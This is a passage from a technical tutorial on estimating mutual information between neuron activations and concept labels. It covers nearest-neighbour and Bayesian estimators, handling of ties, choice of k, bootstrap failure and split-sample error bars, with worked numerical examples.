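Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.0, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.6 on four inputs without the concept, and 2.0, 3.1, 3.5 and 4.2 on four inputs with it. With k = 1, the analyst needs each input's nearest neighbour with the same label:

| Activation | Concept | Nearest with same label | Distance | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | absent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | absent | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
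| 1.2 | absent | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2.6 | absent | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 2.0 | present | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 3.1 | present | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3.5 | present | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4.2 | present | 3.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

The input at 2.6 has m = 4 because the activations 1.2, 2.0, 3.1 and 3.5 all lie within 1.4 of it. The digamma values are ψ(1) = −0.577, ψ(3) = 0.923, ψ(4) = 1.256 and ψ(8) = 2.016. The mean of ψ(m) is therefore (6 × −0.577 + 0.923 + 1.256)/8 = −0.161, and

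Î(T;C) = 2.016 − 0.577 − 1.256 + 0.161 ≈ 0.343 nats,

or 0.495 bits. The two inputs in the region of overlap, at 2.0 and 2.6, account for all of the shortfall from the highest value the formula can give.

On the same data, the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator gives an entropy of 2.644 nats for all the activations and an average of 2.089 nats within the classes. The difference is an MI estimate of 0.555 nats. The average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.54 in the full sample and 0.71 within the classes, so the errors in the two entropy terms need not cancel. Eight inputs are too few to tell which MI estimate is closer to the truth, but the two differ by 0.21 nats entirely because they use different distances.

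Now suppose the neuron separates the classes perfectly, for instance because every activation with the concept is higher by 10. Every m is then 1, and the estimate is

ψ(8) − ψ(4) = 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 0.760 nats.

The MI cannot be this large, because a two-valued label has an entropy of at most log 2 = 0.693 nats. The excess comes from the part of the formula that estimates the label's entropy, ψ(N) − mean ψ(N_c). Eight inputs from a balanced population often split 5 to 3 or 6 to 2, and the entropy calculated from the observed proportions is then below 0.693. Over all possible splits, it averages 0.626 nats. The digamma formula corrects for this and averages 0.692, but to do so it must exceed 0.693 when the sample splits evenly.

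For a balanced sample the overshoot is about 1/(2N), so with 200 inputs it is only 0.0025 nats.

### Exact zeros and ties

These formulas all assume that no two activations are equal. Many neurons break this assumption because ReLU sets every negative value to exactly zero. The features of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer as a large number of features, also break it because most of them are zero on any given input.

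If an input's k-th neighbour has the same activation, the distance is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The astronomy paper *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) notes that a distribution with a spike at one value does have an infinitely negative differential entropy. The MI remains finite, but an estimator has to treat the spike separately.

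Ross's formula doesn't become infinite at a spike, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose a concept is present in 500 of 1,000 inputs, and a neuron is zero on 400 inputs without the concept and 100 with it. For an input without the concept at zero, the true contribution to the MI is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 nats. With k = 3, the distance to the third neighbour is zero and m is 499, so the formula gives

ψ(1000) + ψ(3) − ψ(500) − ψ(499) ≈ −4.6 nats.

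Half of the inputs contribute this much, and the rest contribute at most 0.69 nats each, so the estimate is at most about −1.95 nats. Yet knowing only whether the neuron's activation is zero gives 0.19 nats of information about the concept.

Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017) solve this in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* by changing k at the spike. When the distance to an input's k-th neighbour is zero, they replace k with the number of other inputs that coincide with it. In the example, 399 other inputs have the same label and activation. Replacing ψ(3) with ψ(399) gives the correct value, 0.47 nats.

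They tested the method on data in which half the points came from a continuous distribution and half from four fixed points. Of the five estimators they compared, only theirs had an error that fell as the sample grew. They also simulated measurements of 20 genes and set some to zero, which resembles what ReLU does to activations. Their estimator did best at recovering the links between the genes.

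Their published formula needs care when k is small. It uses log(m + 1) where Ross uses ψ(m), and for a neuron that perfectly separates a balanced concept, it gives only 0.23 nats at k = 3 and 0.66 at k = 50. This is compatible with their proof of consistency, which requires k to grow with the sample size, but more slowly. For a concept label, an analyst can combine the two methods by keeping Ross's digamma terms and replacing k only at ties.

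Kraskov and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, adding random noise of around 10⁻¹⁰ to every value. The noise spreads the inputs at zero over a tiny interval but leaves their labels mixed in the same proportions throughout it, so Ross's estimator remains correct on average. The estimates vary somewhat more because they depend on the random noise. Gao, Kannan and colleagues found that noise gave unstable results, but the noise in their test had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7, large enough to blur the data.

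Rounding also produces ties. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format with only 128 distinct values between 1 and 2, so thousands of activations in that range must include duplicates. Adding tiny noise is the easier remedy for these ties, provided the analyst first converts the activations to a more precise format, because adding 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 in bfloat16 still gives 1.5.

### Choosing k

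A small k gives narrow intervals that follow the density closely but contain few inputs, so the estimate varies more from sample to sample. A large k reduces this variation but averages the density over a wider range and usually makes the estimate too low. Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4, and Ross found that k = 3 worked well for labels.

More recent tests favour an even smaller k. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared values of k from 1 to 20 and found that KSG had the lowest average error at k = 1 for all six distributions. For correlated normal variables, the error rose from 1.80 at k = 1 to 2.85 at k = 20. But the tests included true MI as high as 10 nats, where KSG's main problem is underestimation, which a small k reduces. MI with a two-valued label can't exceed 0.693 nats,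 so scatter in the estimates matters more, and this is a weak reason to prefer k = 1 for concepts.

The data can help in choosing k. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data*, split a sample into smaller and smaller parts and estimate the MI in each. If the average estimate drifts by more than the scatter can explain as the parts shrink, the estimator is biased at that k. Among the values of k without drift, they choose the one with the least scatter. For 400 pairs of normal variables with a correlation of 0.6, the estimate was clearly too low at k = 20 and needlessly noisy at k = 1, while k = 4 had little of either problem. They advise checking that the estimate is stable over about a tenfold range of sample sizes, and warn against using the drift to correct the estimate, because nobody knows the formula for the bias.

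The choice of k is more limited when a concept is rare. If only 10 of 1,000 inputs have the concept and k = 3, the interval around each of those 10 must include at least three of the other nine. Splitting such a sample soon leaves parts with too few inputs that have the concept for a k-th neighbour to exist.

Tokens that inherit their document's label can inflate this estimate too. If a token's nearest neighbours all come from its own document, m stays close to k whether or not the neuron responds to the concept. Increasing k beyond the number of tokens in a document would bring in neighbours from other documents, but the estimate would lose local detail. Sampling only one token per document avoids the problem.

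### The scale of the activations

Shifting or rescaling a neuron's activations doesn't change which inputs are neighbours, so the estimate stays the same. Other invertible transformations can change the estimate, even though they leave the true MI unchanged. For example, replacing the eight activations in the worked example with their exponentials moves the higher ones far apart. The input originally at 2.0 then has five inputs within the distance to its nearest match, up from three, and the estimate falls from 0.343 to 0.187 nats.

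Kraskov and colleagues advise transforming very skewed data to make them more symmetric. On one such distribution, their method failed on the raw data but gave excellent results after they took logarithms. Holmes and Nemenman propose a standard transformation, which replaces each value with the number that would have the same rank in a sample from a normal distribution. They tested it on 10,000 pairs of heavily skewed variables with a true MI of 0.322 bits. The estimates were far too low at every k they tried until they applied the transformation, which brought them close to the true value and made them hardly depend on k.

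Ranking also makes the estimate invariant to any increasing transformation of a neuron's activations, so neurons with differently shaped distributions are easier to compare. Equal activations should get the same rank, or the ranking will spread a spike at zero across a wide range of artificial values.

When the estimate uses several neurons at once, even simply rescaling one of them can change the result. A neuron whose activations vary 100 times more than another's will almost entirely determine which inputs count as neighbours. Scaling each neuron to the same variance prevents this, but distances still become less informative as the number of neurons grows.

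### Negative estimates

Kraskov and colleagues found in every simulation that KSG estimates averaged zero when the variables were independent, whatever their distributions, but they could not prove this and left it as a conjecture. Some estimates for a neuron unrelated to the concept should therefore be negative, even though MI itself cannot be.

Ross's estimator has an expected value of exactly zero when the label is independent of the activation, because the activations in each class then follow the same distribution as the whole sample. The proof calculates the expected logarithm of the probability inside the interval that reaches an input's k-th neighbour with the same label. Calculated from the inputs in that class, it is ψ(k) − ψ(N_c). Calculated from all the inputs, it is the mean of ψ(m) − ψ(N). Both expressions give the expected value of the same quantity, so they are equal and cancel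 in the expected value of the estimate.

Replacing negative estimates with zero biases the average upward, because negative errors no longer cancel positive ones. If the estimates for a neuron unrelated to the concept are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, their average rises from zero to 0.02 nats. Over thousands of neurons, this bias would look like a small amount of information spread throughout the network.

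Holmes and Nemenman accept negative estimates whose error bars include zero, but treat consistently and significantly negative ones as evidence of a serious problem. On their skewed data, some estimates became negative as the sample grew. For a single neuron and a label, ties are the most likely cause of significantly negative estimates, as the example with 500 zeros shows. Deciding whether an estimate is significantly negative requires a standard error, and the ordinary bootstrap gives a misleading one because it duplicates inputs.

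### Strong dependence

KSG also has a ceiling set by the sample size. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, derived it from the version of KSG that uses rectangles. Each strip must contain at least the k neighbours in the rectangle, so for two single variables the estimate can be no higher than

ψ(N) − ψ(k) − 1/k.

With 1,000 inputs and k = 3, the estimate cannot exceed 5.65 nats, however closely the variables are related. Because ψ(N) grows only as the logarithm of N, the number of inputs needed grows exponentially with the true MI. Estimating a true MI of 10 nats to within 0.1 nats would take at least 20,000 inputs at k = 1, and KSG needed more than that in simulations.

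KSG is inaccurate when two variables are almost exactly related because it assumes constant density within a rectangle around each group of neighbours. The points lie along a thin line, so the rectangle is mostly empty. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan fit a smaller, tilted rectangle to each group and correct the estimate for the difference in volume. For a linear relationship among five variables, their method came close to the true value with 100 samples, while KSG had not reached it with 100,000. The correction works less well for sharply curved relationships because it treats the points in each group as lying along a straight line.

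This limit matters for continuous ratings, and for information between a layer and its input. It matters much less for a two-valued concept, whose MI is at most 0.693 nats, a value Ross's estimator can reach even with eight inputs. In low dimensions, Foresti and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than methods that train a neural network to estimate MI, and used a fraction of the computation.

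Ross's estimator can still miss a strong relationship with fine detail. Suppose a neuron's range is divided into 500 narrow bands, and the concept is present only in every other band. The activation then determines the label exactly, and the true mutual information is 0.693 nats. With 1,000 inputs, each band holds only about two, so the third-nearest neighbour with the same label usually lies in a different band, with inputs of the other class in between. The estimate would be close to zero. With a million inputs, each band would hold about 2,000, and the estimate would be close to the true value.

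## Error bars for nearest-neighbour estimates

KSG and Ross's estimator each return a single number, which doesn't show how much the estimate might vary between samples. François, Rossi and colleagues (2007), in *Resampling methods for parameter-free and robust feature selection with mutual information*, simulated an output that depended equally on two of its inputs. With 100 samples, the nearest-neighbour estimates for those two inputs were far apart. In Holmes and Nemenman's simulations, KSG returned 0.2802 bits for 1,000 pairs whose true MI was 0.32 bits. Without an error bar, an analyst can't tell how many of those four digits are reliable.

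### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is the usual way to get a standard error when there is no formula. The analyst draws N inputs with replacement from the N in the data, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these estimates serves as the standard error.

About 63% of the inputs in a bootstrap sample have at least one exact copy elsewhere in the sample. A copy has the same activation and label, so it becomes the nearest neighbour, at distance zero. The formulas treat these pairs as real structure at a very fine scale.

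When a neuron is unrelated to a balanced concept, Ross's estimator with k = 1 and tiny noise added to break the ties gives bootstrap estimates that average about 0.38 nats, or 0.55 bits. The true MI is zero, and estimates from fresh samples would average zero. For every input with a copy, the copy is the only other input within the nearest-neighbour distance, so the input contributes log 2, or 0.693 nats, the same as if the neuron determined the concept. The other 37% of inputs contribute about −0.155 nats on average. A larger k weakens the effect, because it then takes more copies of an input to fill its neighbourhood.

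Holmes and Nemenman tested KSG with k = 1 on 200 pairs from a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, for which the true MI is 0.32 bits. Twenty independent samples gave 0.32 ± 0.12 bits, but bootstrapping a single sample gave 1.32 ± 0.21 bits. The bootstrap average was about four times too high, and the standard deviation was nearly twice what it should have been. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) repeated the experiment with k = 3 and also found an average about four times too high, though its own estimator, based on Gaussian mixtures, gave accurate results with a bootstrap.

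*On the failure of the bootstrap for Chatterjee's rank correlation* (Lin and Han, 2023) gives reason to doubt that subtracting the shift and keeping the spread would fix the bootstrap. Chatterjee's correlation sorts the data by one variable and compares the ranks of the other variable between adjacent points, so it too depends on a fixed number of nearest neighbours. Lin and Han proved that the bootstrap gets its variance wrong when the variables are independent, and used simulations for the dependent case. With 10,000 pairs, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals essentially never contained the true value. After correction for the average shift, they contained it 92% of the time for independent variables but only 77% of the time for a correlation of 0.9. These figures were no better than with 1,000 pairs. The bootstrap fails here for the same reason as it does for KSG, though nobody has proved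 a general theorem that covers all nearest-neighbour statistics.

Smaller samples avoid most of the duplicates. If an analyst draws 100 inputs with replacement from 10,000, about 1% of the drawn inputs have a copy in the sample. Dette and Kroll (2023), in *A Simple Bootstrap for Chatterjee's Rank Correlation*, proved that a bootstrap with smaller samples works for Chatterjee's correlation whenever that statistic is approximately normal in large samples. Drawing without replacement removes the duplicates altogether.

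### Estimating the variance from separate parts

Holmes and Nemenman's replacement for the bootstrap relies on how the variance shrinks with sample size. A nearest-neighbour estimate is an average of N contributions, each of which depends on only a few nearby inputs. For large enough N its variance should therefore be B/N, where B is a constant that depends on the data. The analyst finds B as follows:

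1. Choose a small whole number g and split the inputs at random into g equal parts, with no input in more than one part.
2. Estimate the MI separately in each part, and calculate the variance V_g of the g estimates.
3. Each part has N/g inputs, so V_g should be about gB/N. Divide it by g to estimate the variance for the full sample.
4. Repeat this for each g from 2 to 10 and combine the results:

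σ² = Σ (g − 1)(V_g / g) / Σ (g − 1).

The weights g − 1 are larger for splits with more parts, because a variance calculated from ten numbers is more reliable than one from two.

For example, suppose an analyst splits 2,000 inputs into ten parts of 200, and the estimates from these parts have a standard deviation of 0.07 bits. Dividing their variance of 0.0049 by ten gives a variance of 0.00049 for the full-sample estimate, or a standard error of 0.022 bits. If the other splits give similar results, the 95% interval is the full-sample estimate plus or minus 0.043 bits.

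The standard error is itself uncertain. If the nine splits were independent, σ would typically be off by about 11%. But they reuse the same inputs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

In simulations with correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, Holmes and Nemenman found that the variance fell as 1/N once samples had more than about 50 pairs. They applied the procedure to one sample of 1,000 pairs, and the estimated variance almost matched the variance across 100,000 independent samples. The 1/N rule also held for heavily skewed data after they transformed each variable to a normal distribution. The rule fails if the parts are too small, which limits how large g can be.

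They advise against splitting the data several times with the same g, because the repeated splits are not independent. That is a good reason not to count each split as new evidence about the precision of σ, but a less convincing reason never to average over splits. If the estimator were a plain average, averaging V_g over all possible splits would give exactly the ordinary variance formula, which is much more stable than the result of one split. Nearest-neighbour estimates behave similarly enough that averaging should help, although the formula for the uncertainty of σ no longer applies.

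Hartung and Khatova (2024), in *Information-theoretic evaluation of covariate distributions models*, do use overlapping samples. They estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. MI is the special case that compares the actual pairs of activation and label with the pairs that would occur if the two were independent. From n inputs they draw 1,000 subsamples of size n^(2/3) without replacement (464 inputs each if n is 10,000). They build a confidence interval from the spread of the estimates, corrected for the difference in sample size.

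### Judging drift against the standard error

The same parts can be used for the bias check described earlier, where an estimate that drifts as the parts get smaller suggests that k is unsuitable. Some drift also occurs by chance. Each of the g parts gives an estimate with variance gB/N, so their average has variance B/N, the same as the full-sample estimate. With a standard error of 0.022 bits, chance could easily produce a drift of 0.01 bits but is unlikely to produce one of 0.1 bits. The errors in the average and the full-sample estimate partly cancel because both use the same inputs, so the standard error is a cautious measure of how much drift to expect by chance.

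The analyst therefore has to estimate the standard error at each candidate k, then judge the drift at that k, and only then choose a k. Holmes and Nemenman did this for the activity of two proteins in 335 mouse cells and preferred k = 4, as they had for simulated normal data.

A visible drift also suggests correcting the estimate by plotting the estimates against the number of parts and extending the line to an infinite sample. Whether this is justified depends on what is known about the bias. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) uses this correction for the information between the activity of many neurons and a stimulus, where analysis shows that the bias is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so the points should lie on a straight line. For a single neuron, the theory of nearest-neighbour estimators gives only a bound on the bias. The bound is a power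 of k/N that depends on how smooth the density is and how heavy its tails are, and the analyst knows neither.

Holmes and Nemenman therefore warned against extrapolating. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) estimate MI with a different kind of estimator, a trained neural network. They extrapolate if the estimates lie roughly on a straight line and otherwise report that the estimation failed. For nearest-neighbour estimates, the older advice against extrapolating still seems right, because a line that fits subsets of 200 to 2,000 inputs may not continue beyond 2,000, but it is worth adopting the option of reporting a failure.

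### Intervals from large-sample theory

Splitting is unnecessary if theory supplies the variance. Berrett, Samworth and Yuan (2016), in *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances*, studied the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator. They compared it with an ideal one that knows the density f and averages −log f over the inputs. In up to three dimensions, for smooth densities with light enough tails, the two have the same distribution in large samples. It is a normal distribution centred on the true entropy, with variance V/N, where V is the variance of log f across inputs. The neighbour distances already provide an estimate of log f at each input, so the analyst can estimate V from them too. The 95% interval is then

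Ĥ ± 1.96 √(V̂/N).

This result requires k to grow with the sample size. The paper suggests the sixth power of log N as a choice that meets the conditions, but this is larger than N until N reaches about 24 million. The theorem is therefore little help in choosing k for a few thousand inputs.

With a small fixed k, the interval is too narrow. Berrett and colleagues calculated how much variance a fixed k adds to V. For one-dimensional data, it adds 2.14 at k = 1, 0.64 at k = 3 and 0.39 at k = 5, whatever the density. V is only 0.5 for a normal distribution, so at k = 3 the true variance is more than twice what the formula gives, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true entropy about 81% of the time. The calculation for k above 1 is partly heuristic, but it is a strong reason not to combine this formula with the k = 3 that Ross recommends.

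Bias makes these error bars unreliable when there are many neurons. With d neurons, N inputs and k nearest neighbours, the leading term of the bias shrinks as (k/N)^(2/d), while the standard error shrinks as 1/√N. If k stays fixed, the two shrink at the same rate with four neurons, and the bias shrinks more slowly with more than four. With ten neurons, ten times as many inputs cut the standard error by 68% but the bias by only 37%, so the interval narrows faster than its centre approaches the true value.

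Weighted estimators reduce this bias by combining estimates at several values of k. In four dimensions, for example, the leading bias at k = 2 is 1.5 times that at k = 1. Three times the estimate at k = 1 minus twice the estimate at k = 2 therefore has no leading bias, since 3 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, and it still estimates the entropy because the weights 3 and −2 add up to 1. Berrett and colleagues use larger, well-spaced values of k, because weights like these would greatly increase the variance when k is so small. With suitable weights, their normal approximation holds in any number of dimensions.

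However, the density must be smoother as the dimension d grows, with roughly more than d/2 derivatives. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, that means over 500 derivatives, which no analyst could check. The number of bias terms to cancel also grows, to 250 for such a layer.

A confidence interval for entropy does not directly give one for MI, because the errors in the entropies of T and of T within each class are correlated. A two-valued concept label divides the activations into two samples, and the MI depends on their two densities and the concept's prevalence. In *Efficient two-sample functional estimation and the super-oracle phenomenon*, Berrett and Samworth (2019) study quantities that depend on two unknown densities, such as divergences. They proved that a weighted nearest-neighbour estimator is approximately normal in large samples, and that the resulting confidence intervals are as narrow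 as possible. This is the closest theoretical result to what an analyst of concepts needs. It applies to continuous activations, so neurons with many exact zeros need separate treatment. An unknown prevalence also adds uncertainty. For a single neuron and a few thousand inputs, splitting the data is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

### Testing for zero information

A permutation test addresses a narrower question, which is whether the data are compatible with an MI of zero. Berrett and Samworth (2017), in *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information*, describe a version based on nearest neighbours. Adapted to a concept, the test recomputes the estimate after each of R shuffles of the labels. The p-value is

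p = (1 + number of shuffled estimates at least as high as the real one) / (R + 1).

The added 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real data as one of the R + 1 arrangements. If activation and label are independent, all these arrangements are equally likely, so the real estimate ranks in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size and any k fixed in advance, even if the estimator is biased, because the same bias affects the shuffled estimates. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. If the inputs are tokens that inherit their document's label, the analyst has to shuffle labels between whole documents.

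Trying several values of k and keeping the smallest p-value invalidates the permutation test's limit on its false positive rate. Berrett and Samworth offer a version of the test that preserves this limit by averaging the estimates over k from 1 to 20, in both the real and shuffled data.

The spread of the shuffled estimates can't serve as an error bar for a positive estimate, because shuffling removes the variation that arises when some activations are more informative than others. If a neuron is unrelated to the concept, log₂ [f(t|c) / f(t)] is zero for every input, so the estimates of the idealised analyst from earlier, who knows the density curves, don't vary. For the example neuron with an MI of 0.486 bits, the same logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.81 bits across inputs.

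Shuffling doesn't reveal the bias at positive MI either. It makes the label independent of the activation, and Ross's estimator then averages zero even when k is so large that it badly underestimates the MI of an informative neuron. A high p-value is not evidence that the MI is zero, since the sample may be too small to detect a positive MI.

### A procedure for one neuron and one concept

For a single neuron and a two-valued concept label, these methods combine as follows:

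1. Keep one input from each independent unit, such as one token per document. Convert the activations to a precise number format and deal with ties.
2. Compute Ross's estimate on the full sample for several values of k, such as 1, 3, 5 and 10.
3. Split the inputs with the concept and the inputs without it separately, and give each part an equal share of both. Increase the number of parts up to ten, but stop while each part still has several times k inputs with the concept.
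4. Calculate σ at each k, and add the correction for prevalence described below.
5. Discard any k at which the average estimate drifts by much more than σ. If none remains, report that the estimate is unreliable.
6. From the remaining values of k, choose the one with the smallest σ, and report the full-sample estimate with an interval of ±1.96σ.
7. Run a permutation test if it matters whether the MI could be zero. Average over a fixed set of k, or repeat the choice of k in every shuffle.

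The stratified splits in step 3 keep the prevalence the same in every part, which matters most for rare concepts. If 40 inputs have the concept and k = 3, even a stratified split into ten parts leaves only four of them in each part, so four parts is a more sensible limit. With splits into two, three and four parts, σ is typically off by about 30%, and the drift check covers only a fourfold range of sample sizes, not the tenfold range that Holmes and Nemenman recommend.

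Stratified splits also hide some of the variance. In a random sample the number of inputs with the concept varies, and the estimate varies with it, but stratification holds that number fixed. The missing variance is approximately

p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)² / N,

where p is the prevalence and a₁ and a₀ are the average contributions to the estimate from inputs with and without the concept. The analyst adds this to σ². For a balanced concept and a symmetric neuron, a₁ and a₀ are equal and the correction is zero. For the example neuron and a concept with a prevalence of 1%, it matters a great deal. With 10,000 inputs, the idealised analyst's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.0036 bits, but only 0.0025 bits if every sample contains exactly 100 inputs with the concept. An analyst who deliberately collected 100 such inputs should leave out the correction, provided the estimand uses that fixed prevalence.

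A standard error of zero is also misleading. If the activations with and without a balanced concept don't overlap in 200 inputs, every part will give its maximum estimate, so the estimates won't vary. But a neuron that was wrong on 1.5% of inputs would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in that sample, and its MI could be as low as 0.89 bits.

The most serious omission is bias that barely changes over the available range of sample sizes. Suppose the full-sample estimate has a bias of 0.04 bits and a standard error of 0.02 bits. How visible the bias is when the analyst splits the data into ten parts depends on how quickly it shrinks with N:

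| Bias shrinks in proportion to | Bias in the full sample (bits) | Bias in parts of N/10 (bits) | Drift (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1/√N | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1/N^0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The drift check would easily detect the first bias and probably the second. In the last case, the drift is only half the standard error, so the estimate would pass the check, but the nominal 95% interval would contain the true MI only about 48% of the time.

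The earlier neuron with 500 narrow bands is a more extreme case. Ross's estimate is close to zero both with all 1,000 inputs and when they are split into parts of 100, so it shows no drift. The splits would give a narrow interval around zero, although the true MI is 1 bit.

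## Bayesian nonparametric estimators

Each joint distribution of activation and label determines a value of mutual information (MI), so a posterior over joint distributions gives a posterior over MI. An analyst can take a credible interval from this posterior without splitting the sample. A nonparametric prior covers distributions of any shape, rather than only those in a parametric family such as the normal distributions.

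### Counting labels in bins

The simplest case is an activation sorted into bins. With r labels and s bins, the data form an r × s table of counts, and the unknowns are the true cell probabilities. The usual prior for these probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which has the same effect as adding imaginary inputs to each cell. The posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, and its parameter for each cell is the sum of the real and imaginary counts.

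To draw from this posterior, the analyst samples a number for each cell from a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is the cell's count. The analyst then divides these numbers by their sum to get a table of probabilities, and computes the MI of that table. Repeating this a few thousand times approximates the posterior.

Hutter, in *Distribution of Mutual Information*, derived formulas that make the simulation unnecessary in large samples. If n is the total count, the posterior mean is approximately

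E[I] ≈ plug-in value + (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n),

where the plug-in value is the MI of the table if its proportions were exactly right. The posterior variance is approximately the variance of the log probability ratio across inputs, divided by n + 1. This is nearly the formula that gave the idealised analyst's standard error, with proportions in place of known densities.

Suppose the analyst records only the sign of the example neuron's activation on 200 inputs. The activation is positive on 84 of the 100 inputs with the concept and negative on 84 of the 100 without it. With no imaginary inputs, the plug-in value is 0.366 bits and the added term is 0.004 bits. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.88 bits, so the posterior standard deviation is 0.88/√201, or 0.062 bits, and the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.49 bits. With 2,000 inputs in the same proportions, the interval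 would run from 0.33 to 0.40 bits. It would exclude the full activation's MI of 0.486 bits because the analysis estimates only the information in the sign.

### Unrelated neurons

For 2 labels, 10 bins and 200 inputs, Hutter's added term is 9/400, or 0.0225 nats. When the neuron is unrelated to the concept, the true MI is zero, but the plug-in estimate averages about 0.0225 nats and the posterior mean about 0.045 nats. A standard frequentist correction subtracts the same term from the plug-in estimate, which brings its average close to zero.

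The signs differ because the frequentist calculation fixes the true probabilities and lets the table vary, while the Bayesian calculation fixes the table and averages over the true probabilities that could have produced it. Random variation in the table makes independent variables look dependent, which raises the MI. If the table looks independent, nearly all of the probabilities around it show more dependence, so averaging over them raises the MI again. The Bayesian estimate would be right on average if the true probabilities were drawn from the prior. But a Dirichlet prior gives exact independence a probability of zero, and in a search through thousands of neurons, most may be almost independent of a given concept.

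Hutter notes that the posterior mean stays above zero even for a perfectly independent table, but argues that the posterior standard deviation is large enough for the result to be consistent with zero. That holds for small tables. But if each of the 20 cells contains exactly 10 inputs, the mean is 0.022 nats and the standard deviation is 0.011, so the mean is two standard deviations above zero. The central 95% credible interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.048 nats.

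An interval of this kind never contains zero, because every table drawn from the posterior has some dependence between the neuron and the concept. Its coverage is therefore 0% when the two are unrelated. An analyst who wants to allow for zero can use an interval from 0 to the 95th percentile of the posterior, or run a permutation test.

### When the prior determines the answer

Hutter lists several priors that statisticians regard as uninformative, with 1, 1/2 or 1/(rs) imaginary inputs per cell. With 10 inputs in every cell, the choice hardly matters. It matters a great deal when the bins are narrow. Suppose the analyst sorts 200 inputs into 100 bins of two, and the concept is present in half of them. The exact version of Hutter's formula gives these posterior means for a neuron that determines the concept and for one that is unrelated to it:

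| Imaginary inputs per cell | Neuron that determines the concept (nats) | Unrelated neuron, on average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 1/2 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 1/200 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True MI | 0.693 | 0 |

With one imaginary input per cell, the prior contributes as many inputs as the data, and the two neurons get almost the same estimate. For the neuron that determines the concept, the credible interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.28 nats, far below the true value, so it does not show how wrong the estimate is. A much weaker prior corrects that estimate but leaves the other neuron's badly wrong.

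Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian and Quasi-Bayesian Estimators for Mutual Information from Discrete Data*, showed that a Dirichlet prior on a large table implies a narrow prior on the MI, so small data sets give large biases and intervals that are too narrow. They built a prior that mixes many Dirichlet distributions to make the implied prior on the MI roughly flat. To their surprise, the resulting estimator generally did worse in simulations than cruder methods that estimate entropies separately and combine them.

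Another response is to report how much the answer depends on the prior. Hutter (2009), in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, fixes the total number of imaginary inputs at 1 or 2 and allows any distribution of them across the cells. For a two-valued variable with counts of 3 and 6 and one imaginary input, the expected entropy lies between 0.564 and 0.626 nats. Hutter and Zaffalon (2005), in *Robust Inference of Trees*, derive lower and upper credibility limits for MI in the same way. These limits would not cover the first row of the table above, because the prior there adds 200 imaginary inputs rather than 1 or 2.

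The analyst can also let the data influence the bins. *Bayesian bin distribution inference and mutual information* (Endres and Foldiak, 2005) describes a model whose complexity depends on the data. The model gives an exact expected MI and a strict upper bound on the variance of the MI.

### The Dirichlet process

A Dirichlet process removes the need to choose bins in advance. It is a prior over whole probability distributions, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973, and it has two settings. The base distribution G is the analyst's guess at the true distribution, and the concentration parameter a is the strength of that guess, measured in imaginary inputs. For any division of the possible values into bins A₁, …, A_s, the bins' probabilities have a Dirichlet distribution with parameters aG(A₁), …, aG(A_s). The probability of a bin A averages G(A) and has variance

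G(A)(1 − G(A))/(1 + a).

After n inputs, the posterior is again a Dirichlet process. Its concentration is a + n, and its base distribution is a mixture of the old guess and the data:

a/(a + n) × G + n/(a + n) × Fₙ,

where Fₙ gives each observed input a probability of 1/n. With a = 0.05 and 50 inputs, the guess has a weight of only 0.1%. With a = 5 it has a weight of 9%.

Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, even when the base distribution G is continuous, which makes the process a poor prior for activations. A draw consists of separate points, each with its own probability and a single label. If no two points have the same activation, the activation determines the label, so the draw's MI equals its H(C). For a balanced concept and many inputs, the posterior for MI would therefore be concentrated near 0.693 nats whether or not the neuron responded to the concept.

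The analyst has to smooth the draws to get a useful answer, for example by measuring distances between neighbouring points or by replacing each point with a small continuous distribution.

### Combining the process with neighbour distances

Al-Labadi, Fazeli-Asl and Saberi (2021), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Estimation of Mutual Information*, measure distances. Their method is for vectors of continuous numbers, and works as follows:

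1. Set a to 0.05 and G to a standard normal distribution. Choose a large number N.
2. Draw N points from the posterior base distribution.
3. Draw N random weights that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to (a + n)/N.
4. Estimate the entropy of the whole vector from the distances to each point's k-th nearest neighbour, as in the Kozachenko-Leonenko formula, but with the random weights in place of equal ones. Do the same for each coordinate alone.
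5. Add up the entropies of the coordinates and subtract the entropy of the vector. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.
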